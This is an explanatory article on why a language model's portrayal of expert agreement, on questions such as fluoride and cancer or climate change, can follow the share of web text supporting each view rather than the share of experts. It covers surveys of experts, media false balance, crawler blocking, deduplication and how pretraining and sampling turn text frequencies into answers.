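# Why language models' portrayal of expert balance can follow the volume of web text and not the number of experts

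## What does it mean to portray the balance of expert opinion?

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of documents. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions. Many of those questions concern subjects that specialists have studied for years, and the answers also give readers an impression of how far the specialists agree. That impression can be wrong even when every sentence in the answer is true. One proposed explanation is that people who hold a view do not write in proportion to their numbers, so a model that learns how often a view appears in its training documents may misrepresent how many experts hold it.

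If someone asks an assistant whether fluoridated water causes cancer, the verdict is the plainest signal of the balance of expert opinion, but hedging can give a different impression of the same research. The American Dental Association, which supports fluoridation, answers a nearly identical question with "No" in *Fluoridation Facts* (2025). In a passage that the association quotes, the American Cancer Society described a "general consensus" among reviews that there is no strong evidence of a link, then added that several of the reviews called for further studies. The American Cancer Society's *Water fluoridation and cancer risk* also reports that the International Agency for Research on Cancer deemed fluoride in drinking water "non-classifiable" because the evidence was inadequate to draw conclusions. The Anticancer Lifestyle Program's *Facts about fluoridated water* calls the safety data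 "mixed and conflicting", which would lead someone who read only that page to think that experts were divided.

An assistant can use any of these wordings. It can also convey balance by giving each side a paragraph or by stating what percentage of toxicologists agree. The *portrayed balance* of an answer is how it divides support among views through wording, space and numbers together. These can conflict. If an answer opens with "No" and then spends four paragraphs on tumours in rats, its verdict is one-sided but its body looks even, and two researchers who score it on different features will get different results.

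### How a model comes to have an answer

In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in its *training corpus* from the tokens before it. At each position, the procedure adjusts the model to lower −log p(next token | preceding tokens), which is small when the model gave high probability to the token that came next. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) classifies this as distribution estimation, meaning that a perfect learner would end up with the same probabilities as the process that generated the text. The objective does not measure whether the text is true. Wagner and Abend warn that reading a model's token probabilities as probabilities of events assumes, without justification, that what people say matches what is true.

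Pretraining yields a *base model*, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may continue with an answer, or with more questions if the text looks like an exam. *Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers selected for helpfulness, so the mix of views in those answers may not match the mix in the corpus. They then usually reward the answers that human or automated raters prefer, sometimes with written rules to guide the ratings. As Wagner and Abend point out, the reward stage in practice includes a penalty for moving far from the pretraining distribution, so some of the base model's tendencies may persist.

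Many assistants also use *retrieval*, in which the system fetches documents in response to a user's question and adds them to the model's input. The fetched pages can change that one answer, but they don't change the trained model. Any statement about what "the web" contains therefore needs to specify which collection of documents it describes. For example, the fraction of training documents that blame fluoride for cancer may differ from the fraction among ten pages returned by a search.

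### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

*Expert share* is the fraction of specialists on a question who hold a given view, as measured by a survey or literature review. *Text share* is the fraction of documents on the question in a given collection that support the view. For fluoride and cancer, *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) estimated a supporting ratio of 61% in Dolma, a public pretraining corpus. This ratio describes the text in Dolma and doesn't measure the opinions of cancer researchers.

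The *weight of the evidence* is how strongly the data support or contradict a claim, regardless of who believes it. The National Cancer Institute's *Fluoridated Water* relies on this alone. It begins with the finding that drew attention to the question, a 1991 National Toxicology Program study in which male rats given water high in fluoride for two years developed more bone tumours. It then cites a Public Health Service review of more than 50 human epidemiological studies, which found no detectable cancer risk. One of those studies examined over 2.2 million cancer death records and 125,000 case records from counties with fluoridated water. In 1993 a National Research Council subcommittee reviewed the human studies again, along with six animal studies, and reached the same conclusion. A more direct test in 2011 measured fluoride in healthy bone next to patients' tumours and found no difference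 between people with osteosarcoma and people with other malignant bone tumours. The institute never states how many specialists agree. An assistant working from this sheet could fairly write that the evidence is heavily against a link, but it would be making up the number if it wrote that 95% of experts reject one.

*Public opinion* is the fraction of ordinary people who hold the view. Climate change is a better example here because pollsters track it. According to the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), 59% of American adults in April 2026 thought global warming was mostly human-caused. In the survey behind the Pew Research Center's *Americans on what causes climate change*, conducted a month earlier, 48% thought so, while 22% chose natural patterns, 12% saw no solid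 evidence of warming and 17% were unsure. Differences in question wording and answer options probably explain much of the eleven-point gap. The Yale and George Mason survey also asked people what they thought scientists believe, and 54% said that most scientists think warming is happening, while 25% said that scientists disagree a lot. These answers are beliefs *about* expert share, and they are the closest human counterpart in these polls to a model's portrayed balance.

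### Measuring expert share: the case of climate change

Researchers have three main ways to find out what specialists think. They can survey them, classify published papers by the position each one takes, or look to a panel that reviews the evidence and issues a joint conclusion, as the National Research Council's subcommittee did for fluoride. A panel produces an agreed wording, not a percentage. Researchers have studied expert opinion on human-caused climate change more than on almost any other question.

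In *Consensus revisited*, Myers, Doran and colleagues (2021) sent a survey to 10,929 geoscience faculty and received 2,780 replies. They then independently checked how many papers on climate change each self-described climate expert had published. John Cook and colleagues (2013) rated 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, the source of the well-known 97% figure. In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) repeated the analysis for papers from 2012 onwards, drawing a random sample of 3,000 from 88,125 and excluding 282 that were not climate research.

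| Source | Who or what was counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LSU, on the survey by Myers and colleagues | 2,548 Earth scientists who answered the question on cause | 91.1% say warming is mostly human-caused |
| Myers and colleagues | 153 independently confirmed climate experts | 98.7% |
| Myers and colleagues | Confirmed experts with 20 or more climate papers in 2015–2019 | 100% |
| Cook and colleagues | Abstracts that took a position | 97.1% endorse human causation |
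| Lynas and colleagues | 2,718 climate papers, including those with no position | 99.85% do not reject it |
| Lynas and colleagues | The same papers, without those that took no position | 99.53% |

Much of the spread in the survey figures comes from the choice of who counts as a specialist. LSU's press release, *How has scientific agreement on the anthropogenic nature of climate change evolved*, breaks the replies down by field. Economic geologists, who study mineral and fuel deposits, had the lowest agreement at 84.1%, up from 47% in a similar survey in 2009. Anyone who had taken them as the relevant experts in 2009 would have reported a nearly even split. About three quarters of the people invited to the later survey never replied, and those who did may differ from those who did not.

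When papers are counted, the measured level of agreement depends on which papers are included in the denominator. Of the abstracts that Cook and colleagues rated, 66.4% expressed no position, 32.6% endorsed human causation, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The same ratings therefore show that about a third of abstracts endorsed human causation, that 97.1% of those taking a position did, and that 99.3% did not reject it. Lynas and colleagues prefer to count papers that take no position as part of the consensus. Most of the papers on the impacts of climate change in their sample took no position on its cause, and they think it unlikely that sceptics would publish many such studies without raising the question. They also cite James Powell's argument that a method requiring explicit agreement would fail to find a consensus on plate tectonics, because geologists no longer bother to restate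 it. This reasoning seems right about open dissent but is less convincing as a way to count expert endorsements, since a fisheries biologist who writes about warmer seas may never have examined the cause of the warming. The choice hardly matters here, because only four of their 2,718 papers were sceptical, but it would matter a great deal on a question where a fifth of the papers dissented and most took no position.

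Counting papers can also give a different result from counting people. Skeptical Science, the website of the team behind the 2013 study, reports that the 97.1% rises to 98.4% when one counts authors instead of abstracts, because papers endorsing human causation had more authors on average. The difference is small here, but a few people who publish a great deal could make it much larger, even when only peer-reviewed papers are counted.

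### Is a head count the right standard?

Pearce, Grundmann and colleagues (2017) argue in *Beyond counting climate consensus* that repeated efforts to shore up agreement on minimal claims such as "humans cause global warming" distract from more urgent matters of knowledge, values and policy. They are criticising public communication, but an assistant can make a related mistake. A figure of 97% agreement on the cause of warming doesn't show how far specialists agree on its future pace or on what to do about it. An answer that uses the figure to suggest similar agreement on those questions misrepresents expert opinion.

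A more basic worry is that specialists do not form their views independently. They learn from the same teachers and textbooks and often rely on the same few datasets. If n people estimate something with equally large errors, and the errors of any two of them have correlation ρ, then the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average from n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.2, 100 experts are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones, and adding more experts can never raise that number above five. The formula applies to numerical estimates and not to yes-or-no opinions, but shared influences weaken the evidence from those too. Agreement among 97 of 100 experts is therefore weaker evidence than 97 independent judgments would be, and it does not mean they have a 97% chance of being right.

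Expert majorities have also been wrong. Most geologists resisted continental drift for decades after Alfred Wegener proposed it in 1912, and its central idea is now part of plate tectonics. Lynas and colleagues concede that consensus does not strictly prove a statement about the physical world.

Science has a procedure for limiting how much experts' opinions depend on one another. In *More than 500 people misunderstand climate change*, a climate scientist writing as rasmus (2019) grounds the authority of scientific knowledge in colleagues' independent re-examination of one another's hypotheses. Where they do this, their agreement provides information that a show of hands would not. An outsider also cannot tell in advance which dissenters will prove right, as Wegener did about continental drift, and most do not. Skeptical Science makes the practical case that people frequently defer to experts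 because nobody has the time or capacity to learn about everything.

The disagreement shrinks once we specify what the user wanted to know. If the user asks what specialists think, a head count is the correct answer by definition, even if the specialists are wrong. If the user asks whether fluoride causes cancer, the head count is one piece of evidence, and a good answer would lead with the studies where it can. The share of experts who hold a view is a useful standard for judging models because researchers can measure it independently of the model, and because readers will infer something about it from an answer even if the answer doesn't mention it.

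### A strong and a weak hypothesis

The claim that models follow the volume of text and not the number of experts can mean two things. In its strong form, portrayed balance equals text share: if 60% of the documents support a view, the answer gives that view 60% of the support. In its weak form, text share pulls portrayed balance away from expert share without fixing it. Write E for expert share, T for text share and B for portrayed balance, each as the fraction of support for the same view. Then

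B = E + λ(T − E)

where λ measures the pull. The strong hypothesis sets λ at 1. The weak one requires only that λ be above 0. Suppose 2% of specialists hold a view and 60% of documents support it. The strong hypothesis predicts a portrayed balance of 60%. With λ at 0.2 the prediction is 13.6%, which is far from the text but still nearly seven times the expert share. A λ of 0 would mean that text share has no pull at all, and a negative value that the model overcorrects.

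Separating these possibilities requires questions on which E and T diverge, or experiments that change the text while expert opinion stays the same. When E and T are close, every value of λ predicts much the same answer. A correlation between answers and text share is not enough, because specialists' findings spread into news reports and encyclopaedias. T therefore tends to rise with E, and a model that tracked experts perfectly would appear to track text as well.

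How a researcher measures B also matters. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a coin that favours heads. A model that continues text about the coin will produce "heads" about as often as writers do, including any bias in what they choose to report. To predict the next toss correctly as often as possible, a model should answer "heads" every time. A model that states the probability can, in principle, report the coin's actual bias. Similarly, if a contested view has a text share of 60%, a model that had learned only from document counts might endorse it in 60% of repeated answers, or in all of them. An unqualified endorsement would then seem to contradict the strong hypothesis, even though text alone had produced it. Stated percentages and repeated sampling can test whether B equals T, but a single yes or no can show at most which side the model favoured.

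## Why does a view's share of the web differ from its share of experts?

Suppose 100 specialists have studied a question, and 95 of them hold view A while 5 hold view B. If each wrote one page and nobody else wrote anything, counting pages would give the same result as surveying the specialists. On the real web, some specialists write far more than others, newspapers and other sites repeat some pages more than others, laypeople write too, and many pages never reach a training corpus. A simple formula keeps these effects apart. The volume of text supporting view i in a given corpus is

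W_i = c_i(n_i v_i m_i + l_i)

where n_i is the number of specialists who hold the view and v_i is the average number of pages each of them writes. The multiplier m_i covers press coverage and reposts. It is 1 if nobody repeats a page and 2 if every page gains one copy. Laypeople add l_i pages, and c_i is the chance that a page survives collection and filtering. The text share of view i is W_i divided by the sum of W over all the views.

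In this example, A's specialists write 2 pages each, B's write 20 each, and other sites copy every B page once. We assume for now that every page reaches the corpus.

| Situation | Pages for A | Pages for B | B's text share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every specialist writes 2 pages | 190 | 10 | 5% |
| B's specialists write 20 each | 190 | 100 | 34% |
| Other sites copy every B page once | 190 | 200 | 51% |
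| Someone publishes 100 rebuttals for A | 290 | 200 | 41% |

B's share of the text rises from 5% to just over half without any specialist changing their mind. The rebuttals only bring it down to 41%. A's specialists could write these rebuttals, which would raise v for A, or fact-checkers could, which would raise l.

If laypeople write nothing, the ratio of B's text to A's equals the ratio of their numbers of specialists multiplied by the ratios of v, m and c. In the example, that is 5/95 × 10 × 2 × 1, or about 1.05. Because the advantages multiply, none has to be large. B would also reach half of the text with an advantage of about 2.7 in each of v, m and c.

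Lay text, unlike the other terms, is added. If no specialist holds a view, n is 0 and the formula reduces to W = c × l, so a misconception can still fill as many pages as laypeople write about it. Estimating W requires measuring the other terms, and researchers have measured some of them much better than others.

### Prolific authors

Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019), in *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists*, compared 386 prominent climate contrarians with the 386 most cited authors in a set of about 200,000 research articles on climate change. They drew the contrarians from speakers at Heartland Institute conferences, lead authors of a report by the Nongovernmental International Panel on Climate Change, and people profiled by DeSmog, a website that documents climate disinformation. They counted how many of roughly 100,000 English-language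 media articles, published up to 2016, named members of each group. The articles came from newspapers, magazines, news sites and blogs, but not social media.

| People compared | Outlets | Articles naming contrarians | Articles naming scientists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 386 in each group | All | 26,072 | 17,530 |
| All 386 in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 2,482 | 2,463 |
| 224 published academics in each group | All | 16,670 | 15,896 |
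| 224 published academics in each group | 30 mainstream outlets | 1,619 | 2,235 |

Contrarians lead scientists by 49% across all outlets. That lead almost disappears in the mainstream outlets, and scientists lead by 38% when the comparison is also limited to people with climate publications. (The paper describes the gap in the third row as 1%, but its counts give about 5%.) The contrarians' advantage therefore came mostly from smaller news sites and blogs, and partly from politicians and business people. Much of the coverage of these politicians and business people belongs in the formula's l, since they aren't specialists.

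The researchers made the two groups the same size. They describe their list of contrarians as relatively comprehensive, but the 386 scientists are a small elite in a field with more than 50,000 other researchers in the same publication data. Equal coverage in the mainstream press therefore means that a few hundred contrarians got about as many articles as a few hundred leading scientists, not that contrarians were half of all the expert voices there. That is still a lot of coverage for a view that very few climate specialists hold.

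The selection method also favours the result. DeSmog profiles people who speak publicly against the consensus, so its list tends to include people journalists already know. Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2020), in *Addendum*, a clarification of their method, accept that it would be tautological to show only that contrarians selected this way get more coverage and that scientists selected by citations have more scientific authority. They base their argument instead on comparing coverage and authority together. The 224 published contrarians averaged 15.4 media articles per scientific publication, against 1.04 for the 224 scientists. They also clarify that they counted names without checking context, so an article that debunks a contrarian adds as much to his total as one that agrees with him.

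The research literature shows the opposite pattern. The 224 published contrarians wrote 3,367 climate papers, while the 224 scientists wrote 12,665. A corpus rich in journals would therefore give dissenters a much smaller share of the text than one rich in blogs, and the example's figure of 20 pages for each B specialist would be badly wrong for climate journals. Media coverage also varied widely among contrarians. They appeared in a mean of 104 media articles but a median of 22.5, because a few individuals appeared in more than a thousand.

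Vaccines are a better-known and more disputed example. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *The Disinformation Dozen* (2021) attributed 65% of a sample of anti-vaccine content to twelve people and their organisations. Users had posted or shared the sampled content 812,000 times on Facebook and Twitter between 1 February and 16 March 2021. The centre put the twelve's share at up to 73% on Facebook but only up to 17% on Twitter. Facebook supplied about 85% of the sample, so the combined 65% mostly reflects Facebook.

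Monika Bickert, then Facebook's vice president of content policy, rejected the number in *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (Bickert, 2021). She pointed out that the analysis covered 483 pieces of content from only 30 groups, some with as few as 2,500 users. She said the twelve people accounted for about 0.05% of all views of vaccine-related content on Facebook. That percentage counts views instead of shares, and its denominator includes accurate posts about vaccines. If views were proportional to shares, both figures could be right only if anti-vaccine posts received about 0.07% of all views of vaccine content. This seems too low, so the 30 groups probably made the material look more concentrated than it was. Facebook's figure is also hard to rely on, because Bickert doesn't specify what period it covers and the company had removed more than three dozen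 pages, groups and accounts linked to the twelve. Tech Policy Press criticised Mark Zuckerberg for avoiding a question about how many people had seen COVID-19 misinformation on the platform.

Studies of Twitter suggest that a small number of people can account for a large part of the misinformation shared there. *One Year of COVID-19 Vaccine Misinformation on Twitter* (2022) collected almost 300 million English-language tweets over twelve months and classified the news articles in them by source. About 800 verified accounts produced roughly 35% of the reshares of misinformation on an average day, and one account, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s, accounted for over 13% of retweets. *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter* (2022) cites an earlier finding, from research around an election, that 0.1% of users shared about 80% of the misinformation. These percentages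 differ too much to give a general rule.

Concentration within one side doesn't make that side large, however. In the year of vaccine tweets, material from low-credibility sources was uncommon compared with mainstream news as a whole, but the most popular of these sources had more reshares than the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the World Health Organization. Comparing low-credibility sources only with the two health agencies would make them seem a larger part of the discussion than they were. Shares are also a poor stand-in for web pages, since a Facebook share enters a corpus only if a crawler can collect the page it appears on.

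### Press framing

A reporter who wants to be fair and has time for two interviews may quote one person from each side. If every reporter did this in the 95-to-5 example, A and B would be quoted equally often, and each B specialist would be quoted, on average, 19 times as often as each A specialist. This could happen without any reporter favouring B or misquoting anyone.

Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured how often American newspapers gave balanced coverage to the causes of global warming. They sampled 636 of the 3,543 news stories they found in four leading papers from 1988 to 2002, and 340 of those sampled dealt with whether humans were contributing to warming. Of the 340, 52.65% gave roughly equal attention to the human contribution and to the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain the warming. Another 35.29% presented both sides but emphasised the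 human contribution, 5.88% presented only the human contribution, and 6.18% emphasised doubts about it. Measured against the scientific position in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, press coverage didn't differ significantly in 1988 or 1989, but it did in every year from 1990 to 2002.

A view's share of the text depends on how we count balanced articles, which don't clearly support either view. If we leave them out, 87% of the remaining articles support a human contribution. If we count each one as half for each side, the figure drops to 67%. This is a problem for text share as a measure, because both are fair ways to count the same 340 articles.

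The blog Inkstain (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem in climate coverage but said Boykoff and Boykoff's study confused scientific findings with views about what governments should do. The study's separate measure of policy coverage treated calls for immediate, mandatory action as part of the scientific consensus. The criticism is fair for that measure, because someone can accept the physics and still prefer a voluntary policy. It does not apply to the 52.65% figure, which concerns only the cause of warming.

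Later content analyses, some of them by Maxwell Boykoff, found that balanced coverage of the cause of warming had become much rarer in major newspapers. The parity that Petersen and colleagues found in mainstream outlets may not contradict this, because most of it seems to have come from separate articles about contrarians and about scientists. They suggest that the parity may reflect journalists seeking balance, but only about 7% of the 2,256 articles they read from six large American and British outlets named people from both of their groups (12% in the Wall Street Journal). The true rate of two-sided stories is probably higher, because reporters may also have quoted people who were on neither list. Old stories also remain available after newsrooms change their habits, so a balanced article from 1995 that is still online can enter a corpus collected today.

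Two-sided reporting also affects readers, some of whom go on to write pages of their own. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested this effect in three experiments. Participants saw how many critics had given a film positive, mixed or negative reviews, then estimated its overall score on a review website. Some also read one excerpt each from the most and least favourable reviews, with labels explaining how the excerpts were chosen. Those who read the excerpts were worse at telling well-reviewed films from films that had divided the critics, even though the review counts and labels should have made the effect easy to resist. The effects were small to moderate, and the largest came in the experiment that made participants read the excerpts by having them rate each one.

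Koehler then repeated the test with economics, using a panel of economists at leading American universities. Participants saw the exact percentages of the panel that agreed, disagreed or were uncertain about a statement. For example, 93% agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules, and 2% disagreed. When economists mostly agreed, also reading one comment from each side made participants perceive less agreement and doubt more that there was enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when economists were divided. The study didn't cover scientific controversies and avoided questions on which people already had strong opinions, so the effect on climate or vaccines might be larger or smaller.

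Northwestern University (2022) described experiments on climate change in which false balance could lead audiences to doubt the scientific consensus. It also reported that a statement emphasising the consensus reduced the weight participants gave to climate change deniers. This is compatible with Koehler's result, because stating the proportions can reduce the effect without removing it. An assistant that gives the correct percentage and then quotes one expert from each side may therefore still leave readers thinking that experts are more divided than they are.

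### Which pages reach a corpus

A page counts towards text share only if a crawler collects it and a developer keeps it. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A website can use a file called robots.txt to specify which crawlers may visit which pages. Crawlers don't have to comply, but researchers have found that those run by Common Crawl and several large AI companies do.

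Blocking of AI crawlers spread quickly once publishers knew which ones to name. Fletcher (2024), in *How Many News Websites Block AI Crawlers?*, found that 48% of the most widely used news websites in ten countries were blocking them by the end of 2023. *Infini-News* (2026), which processed 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, describes a wave of new rules against CCBot in the same period. The wave probably began when OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023 and Google announced a similar control in September.

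Reliable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than unreliable ones. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites, classified by ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news sources. Among the sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones excluded at least one AI crawler entirely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In September 2023, the figures were 23% and 4.6%.

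By May 2025, 48.31% of the reputable sites and 3.14% of the misinformation sites excluded CCBot. If all of A's pages in the example were on reputable news sites and all of B's were on misinformation sites, c would be about 0.52 for A and 0.97 for B. B's text share after the rebuttals would then rise from 41% to 56%, more than cancelling the effect of the rebuttals. The effect in real corpora should be smaller, because much of specialists' writing is on university, journal and government sites, and because blocking a crawler today doesn't remove the pages it collected earlier.

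In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) studied 3,668 news outlets and found that 55.4% of those with high ratings for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 8.4% of those with mixed ratings and 3.7% of those with low ones. They also found that outlets with high factual ratings supplied 0.46% of the tokens in the 2020 release of FineWeb, a cleaned English subset of Common Crawl, and 0.26% in the 2025 release. Blocking is a plausible cause of this decline, but two releases can't separate its effect from other changes in what Common Crawl collected. Reliable news was already a tiny part of the corpus, so its decline matters mainly for questions on which news makes up most of the text.

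Other measurements in the same work are less worrying. The share of FineWeb that scored well for educational quality rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. More than 20% of the tokens a related educational dataset collected before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl is now blocked from crawling, so many blocked pages are still in older collections. Several large newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, allow OpenAI's crawlers but exclude others, and Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute such exceptions to licensing agreements. The value of c can therefore differ between developers even for the same page.

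Another weakness of both studies is that they rely on Media Bias/Fact Check to decide which outlets are reliable. NewsGuard, a company that sells its own reliability ratings, found a similar pattern, with 67% of its top-rated news sites blocking AI models, which suggests the gap isn't an artefact of one set of ratings. NewsGuard also says the gap partly explains chatbots' false claims, but a count of sites that block AI models can't establish that. Felix Simon of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, quoted in Fast Company Middle East, noted that some traditional publishers still allow some scraping.

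A site can also refuse to send its pages to a crawler, whatever its robots.txt file contains. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting home pages under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. Under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites appeared to refuse, so the large gap between their robots.txt policies did not show up here. Under the name Anthropic-AI, a gap remained, with 18.0% of reputable sites and 10.2% of misinformation sites appearing to refuse. The difference in what crawlers collect may therefore be smaller than robots.txt files suggest, at least for some crawlers.

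Paywalls lower c too, because a crawler without a subscription collects only what the publisher shows to everyone. Scientific journals often show only a paper's abstract, while a blog post that attacks the paper is free to read in full. Free preprints and press releases narrow the difference. Whether paywalls hurt the majority view therefore depends on how much of its case is free to read elsewhere.

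*Deduplication*, the removal of repeated text, lowers the text share of whichever side has more copies. If a developer removed every exact copy in the example, B would fall from 200 pages to 100, and its text share, with the rebuttals included, would fall from 41% to 26%. FineWeb's makers deduplicated their data, as is common. Deduplication is less effective against rewritten copies, which may share few exact phrases, and some networks of sites publish near-copies in bulk. It also removes text that many legitimate sites repeat word for word, such as agency news stories and official health advice.

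Developers also use *quality filters*, which keep or discard pages according to rules or automatic scores. For the educational subset of FineWeb, the makers had a language model score about half a million snippets from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a simpler model to imitate those scores, applied it to the rest of the collection, and kept text that scored 3 or more. A filter like this should favour textbooks over angry comment threads, which would usually help the majority view. But it doesn't check whether claims are true, so it might keep a calm, well-organised essay for a discredited theory and discard a specialist's hurried correction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also cite evidence that some filters disproportionately remove text from and about minorities. Because these steps can work in opposite directions, counting pages on the live web is a poor way to estimate a view's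 share of the text that remains after filtering. Researchers have counted documents on medical claims and state media in actual training corpora.

### When text overstates agreement

The same factors can also make a majority look larger than it is. Suppose 60 specialists hold view A, 40 hold view B, and each writes 2 pages, giving 120 pages for A and 80 for B. A health agency then adopts A, and hospitals, schools and local governments publish 200 pages repeating its advice. B now has 20% of the text but 40% of the specialists. This can happen without anyone lying, and the agency may have had good reasons to make a single recommendation, since people need to know what to do before researchers agree. But a reader who counted pages would conclude that the experts were far more united than they were.

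Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, on 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization (WHO) stated as a fact on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Official advice at the time concentrated on droplets, surfaces and physical distance. In July, Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an open letter, supported by 239 scientists, urging health authorities to recognise that people could catch the virus from small particles that stay in the air. The WHO later accepted airborne transmission. Nobody had surveyed specialists in March, so the fraction who disagreed then is unknown, but the letter shows that there was real disagreement, which the WHO's statement had left out.

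Experts stay divided on some questions for much longer. In Koehler's panel of economists, 38% agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, 36% disagreed and 27% were uncertain. A corpus in which most pages confidently repeated either answer would misrepresent them. Platforms can add to the problem by removing dissent before crawlers collect it. Bickert reported that Facebook had taken down more than 20 million pieces of content under its rules on COVID-19 and vaccine misinformation, and acknowledged in the same post that expert guidance had changed and would change again. Much of that material was probably false, but any rule that enforces current guidance will also remove some statements that specialists later accept.

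## How does pretraining turn shares of text into answers?

In the 95-to-5 example, view B had 51% of the pages, or 41% once someone had published rebuttals. Pretraining a model on those pages pushes its probabilities towards how often each continuation follows a particular prompt in the text. Those frequencies can be very different from B's overall share.

### Why the loss favours the corpus's frequencies

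In the simplest case, each of the 390 pages contains the words "The cause is", followed by a single token, A or B. The token is A on 190 pages and B on 200. The words before it are always the same, so the model has to use one probability for B on every page. Call it q. The loss is −log q on a page that continues with B and −log(1 − q) on a page that continues with A. Averaged over all the pages, it is

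L(q) = −f log q − (1 − f) log(1 − q)

where f is the fraction of pages that continue with B, here 200/390. Raising q lowers the loss on B's pages and raises it on A's. The two effects balance where the derivative, −f/q + (1 − f)/(1 − q), equals zero, and the only solution is q = f. With natural logarithms, a model that gives B a probability of 51% has an average loss of about 0.69. A model that gave B 5%, its share of the specialists, would have a loss of about 1.56. Training would therefore pull a model away from the expert share even if it started there. The same argument works for any number of possible continuations.

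Real training only approximates this. The loss applies at every position in the text, so a page that repeats B's claim ten times counts for more than a page that makes it once. Text share does not reflect this difference because it counts documents. Most prompts also never appear word for word in the corpus, so the model has to generalise from similar text.

Frequency still matters a lot in practice. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that accuracy on a factual question rises with the number of related documents in the corpus, and that removing those documents before pretraining lowers it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found the same relationship between frequency and recall across languages, and that it appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger later. *LMEnt* (2025) also found that models recall frequent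 facts better, although they kept forgetting some facts while learning others.

These results concern whether a model recalls a fact, not how it divides support between rival claims. *DYNAMICQA* (2024) comes closer to the second question by considering facts that change over time. A corpus contains several versions of each such fact, and the paper proposes that a model will then spread its probability over several competing answers.

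### Sampling and the likeliest answer

A system then has to turn these probabilities into words. If it *samples*, it picks each continuation at random with the probability the model gave it. It can instead always pick the most likely one. Many systems do something in between by setting a *temperature*, τ. They raise each probability to the power 1/τ and rescale the results to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the continuations that were already most likely.

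| B's text share | B's share of sampled answers | Same, at temperature 0.5 | Always taking the likeliest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 51% | 53% | 100% |
| 41% | 41% | 32% | 0% |

The rebuttals lowered B's text share by ten points. If the system samples its answers, the rebuttals have a modest effect, but if it always picks the most likely answer, they remove B altogether. Either way, a single answer doesn't show that the pages disagree. Wagner and Abend make this point with a model that answers "Is Earth flat or round?" in proportion to a 2022 survey of American adults. About one in ten of its answers would confidently assert that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend would prefer every answer to describe the division of opinion and the scientific evidence.

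The most likely *string* may also express a less likely *view*. Suppose B has 41% of the text and all its supporters use one slogan, while A's supporters divide their 59% equally among six wordings. Each of A's wordings then has a probability of about 10%, compared with 41% for the slogan. A side that repeats a single phrase can therefore supply the most likely string even when it has less of the text.

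### Different prompts draw on different documents

The words in a prompt carry information about what kind of document they come from. For an ideal learner,

P(B | prompt) = Σ_k P(k | prompt) × P(B | k, prompt)

where k runs over kinds of document. The model doesn't look anything up when it answers. The formula describes the prediction it would make if it had learned the corpus's regularities perfectly.

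Suppose that 150 of the 390 pages are in a clinical style and only 10 of these support B. The other 240 are blogs and forum posts, and 190 of these support B, so the total for B is still 200. The weights for the last two prompts in this table are invented.

| Prompt | Weight on clinical pages | Probability of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives no hint of the kind of page | 38% | 51% |
| "A doctor writes" | 90% | 14% |
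| Reads like a forum post | 10% | 72% |

One model, trained once on one corpus, could thus give B anything from 14% to 72%.

The wording of a claim has a similar effect. Somebody who writes "vaccines cause" is usually about to name a harm. A paediatrician who rejects a link with autism is more likely to write "vaccines do not cause", so the wording already differs before the word "autism". Some pages that reject the link also contain "vaccines cause autism", in phrases such as "the myth that vaccines cause autism". "Autism" could therefore be the most likely continuation of "vaccines cause" even if most pages in the corpus deny the link.

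People also leave out what they think is obvious. Wagner and Abend cite research in which language models were biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow. A settled scientific view can likewise be underrepresented in text once specialists stop restating it.

Asking a question also changes the prediction, as in Wagner and Abend's coin example. A model that continues the phrase "The keys to the cabinet" should produce "are" about as often as writers do. If the model is instead asked for the most likely next word, it should almost always produce "are", as long as that is the most common continuation. *Language Model Behavior* also reports that models' factual predictions are highly sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

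So even a perfect learner would not satisfy the strong hypothesis, at least when T is a view's share of all documents on a question. If T is instead its share of the documents that resemble the prompt, the hypothesis is close to true by construction for a base model, but hard to test because almost any answer will match some subset of the corpus. A researcher therefore needs to choose the subset before looking at the answers.

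### A survey result as a fact

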